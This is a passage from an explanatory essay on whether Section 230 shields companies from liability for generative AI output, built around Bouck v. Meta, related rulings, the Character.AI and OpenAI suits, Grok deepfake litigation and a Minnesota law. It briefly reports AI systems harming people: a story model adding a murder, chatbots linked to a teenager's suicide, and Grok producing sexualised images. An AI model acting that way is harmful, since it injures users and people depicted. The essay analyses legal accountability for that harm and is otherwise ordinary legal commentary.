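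The clearest application to generative AI is *Bouck v. Meta*, which the law professor Goldman describes in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). The plaintiffs lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that scammers had advertised it on Facebook and Instagram using a Meta tool that generates ad text and images. In March 2026, a federal district court in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without "inspiration from the scammers", but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

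The court looked at who had supplied the false statements, which is very different from measuring causal shares. On the court's account, the advertisement would not have existed without the scammers' prompt, so a test like those used for the nightly stories would have credited the prompt with the whole effect.

On the same day, the same judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about similar scams. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that its AI had helped to write them. The table compares these decisions with two others that Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* discusses.

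| Case | What the plaintiffs objected to, or what the AI did | Was the company protected? |
|---|---|---|
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Tools that optimised the appearance of advertisements | Not at that stage |
| *Ryan v. X* (2024) | AI used to moderate content | Yes |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | AI that wrote text and made images for advertisements | Not at that stage |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* (March 2026) | Algorithms that spread advertisements | Yes |

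"Not at that stage" matters because the court in *Bouck* had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. It never decided whether Meta's tool had actually written the fraudulent text, because in June 2026 it dismissed the case under a federal law that bars certain state-law claims about securities. The plaintiffs got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped to create the false statements, but that argument brought their case within the federal law. Losing Section 230's protection therefore doesn't make a company liable, because the plaintiff still needs a valid legal claim.

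Lawyers also disagree about the March ruling. In National Law Review's *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies That Provide Generative*, Asena Baran, Alexander Kim and David Halberstadter set out the case for protecting Meta, which is that the tool's output depends on the advertiser's input and the tool works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest. They call the court's treatment of Meta as the possible creator "unprecedented" and say the court could have relied on material contribution alone. The distinction matters because a creator can face direct claims, such as false advertising.

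If other courts followed *Bouck*, a company would struggle to claim that a nightly story was somebody else's content. The user asked only for a short story, and the model added the murder. The podcast line may have inspired the murder, but the scammers' prompts also inspired the output in *Bouck*.

In the autumn of 2026 it was still unsettled how far this reasoning applies to chatbots. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) thought Section 230 almost certainly did not cover AI-generated content, and noted that Character.AI had not relied on it in a lawsuit the company faced. Lawsuits can also proceed on claims about product design. *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, from Moody's, describes how a federal court in Florida let a mother's suit over her son's suicide go forward on claims about the design of Character.AI's product, such as its lack of age checks. The Raine family's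 complaint against OpenAI also concerns design choices. It makes more sense to assess these claims by asking who could foresee and change a danger than by asking who wrote each sentence.

The appeals courts may take time to give a clear answer. In August 2026, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling denying it Section 230 protection, according to *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to* (Cope, 2026). A company denied that protection may have to litigate much more of its case before a higher court reviews the question.

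Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that xAI, which faces a lawsuit over sexualised images produced by Grok, has sued a user over the same kind of material. *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Konnath, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women depicted in such images.

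Legislators can also make the company directly responsible. A Minnesota law that took effect in August 2026 imposes civil penalties of up to $500,000 on companies whose AI turns real people's pictures into sexual images without consent, and it allows victims to seek damages. According to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*, a federal judge has refused to suspend the law while xAI challenges it on free speech grounds.
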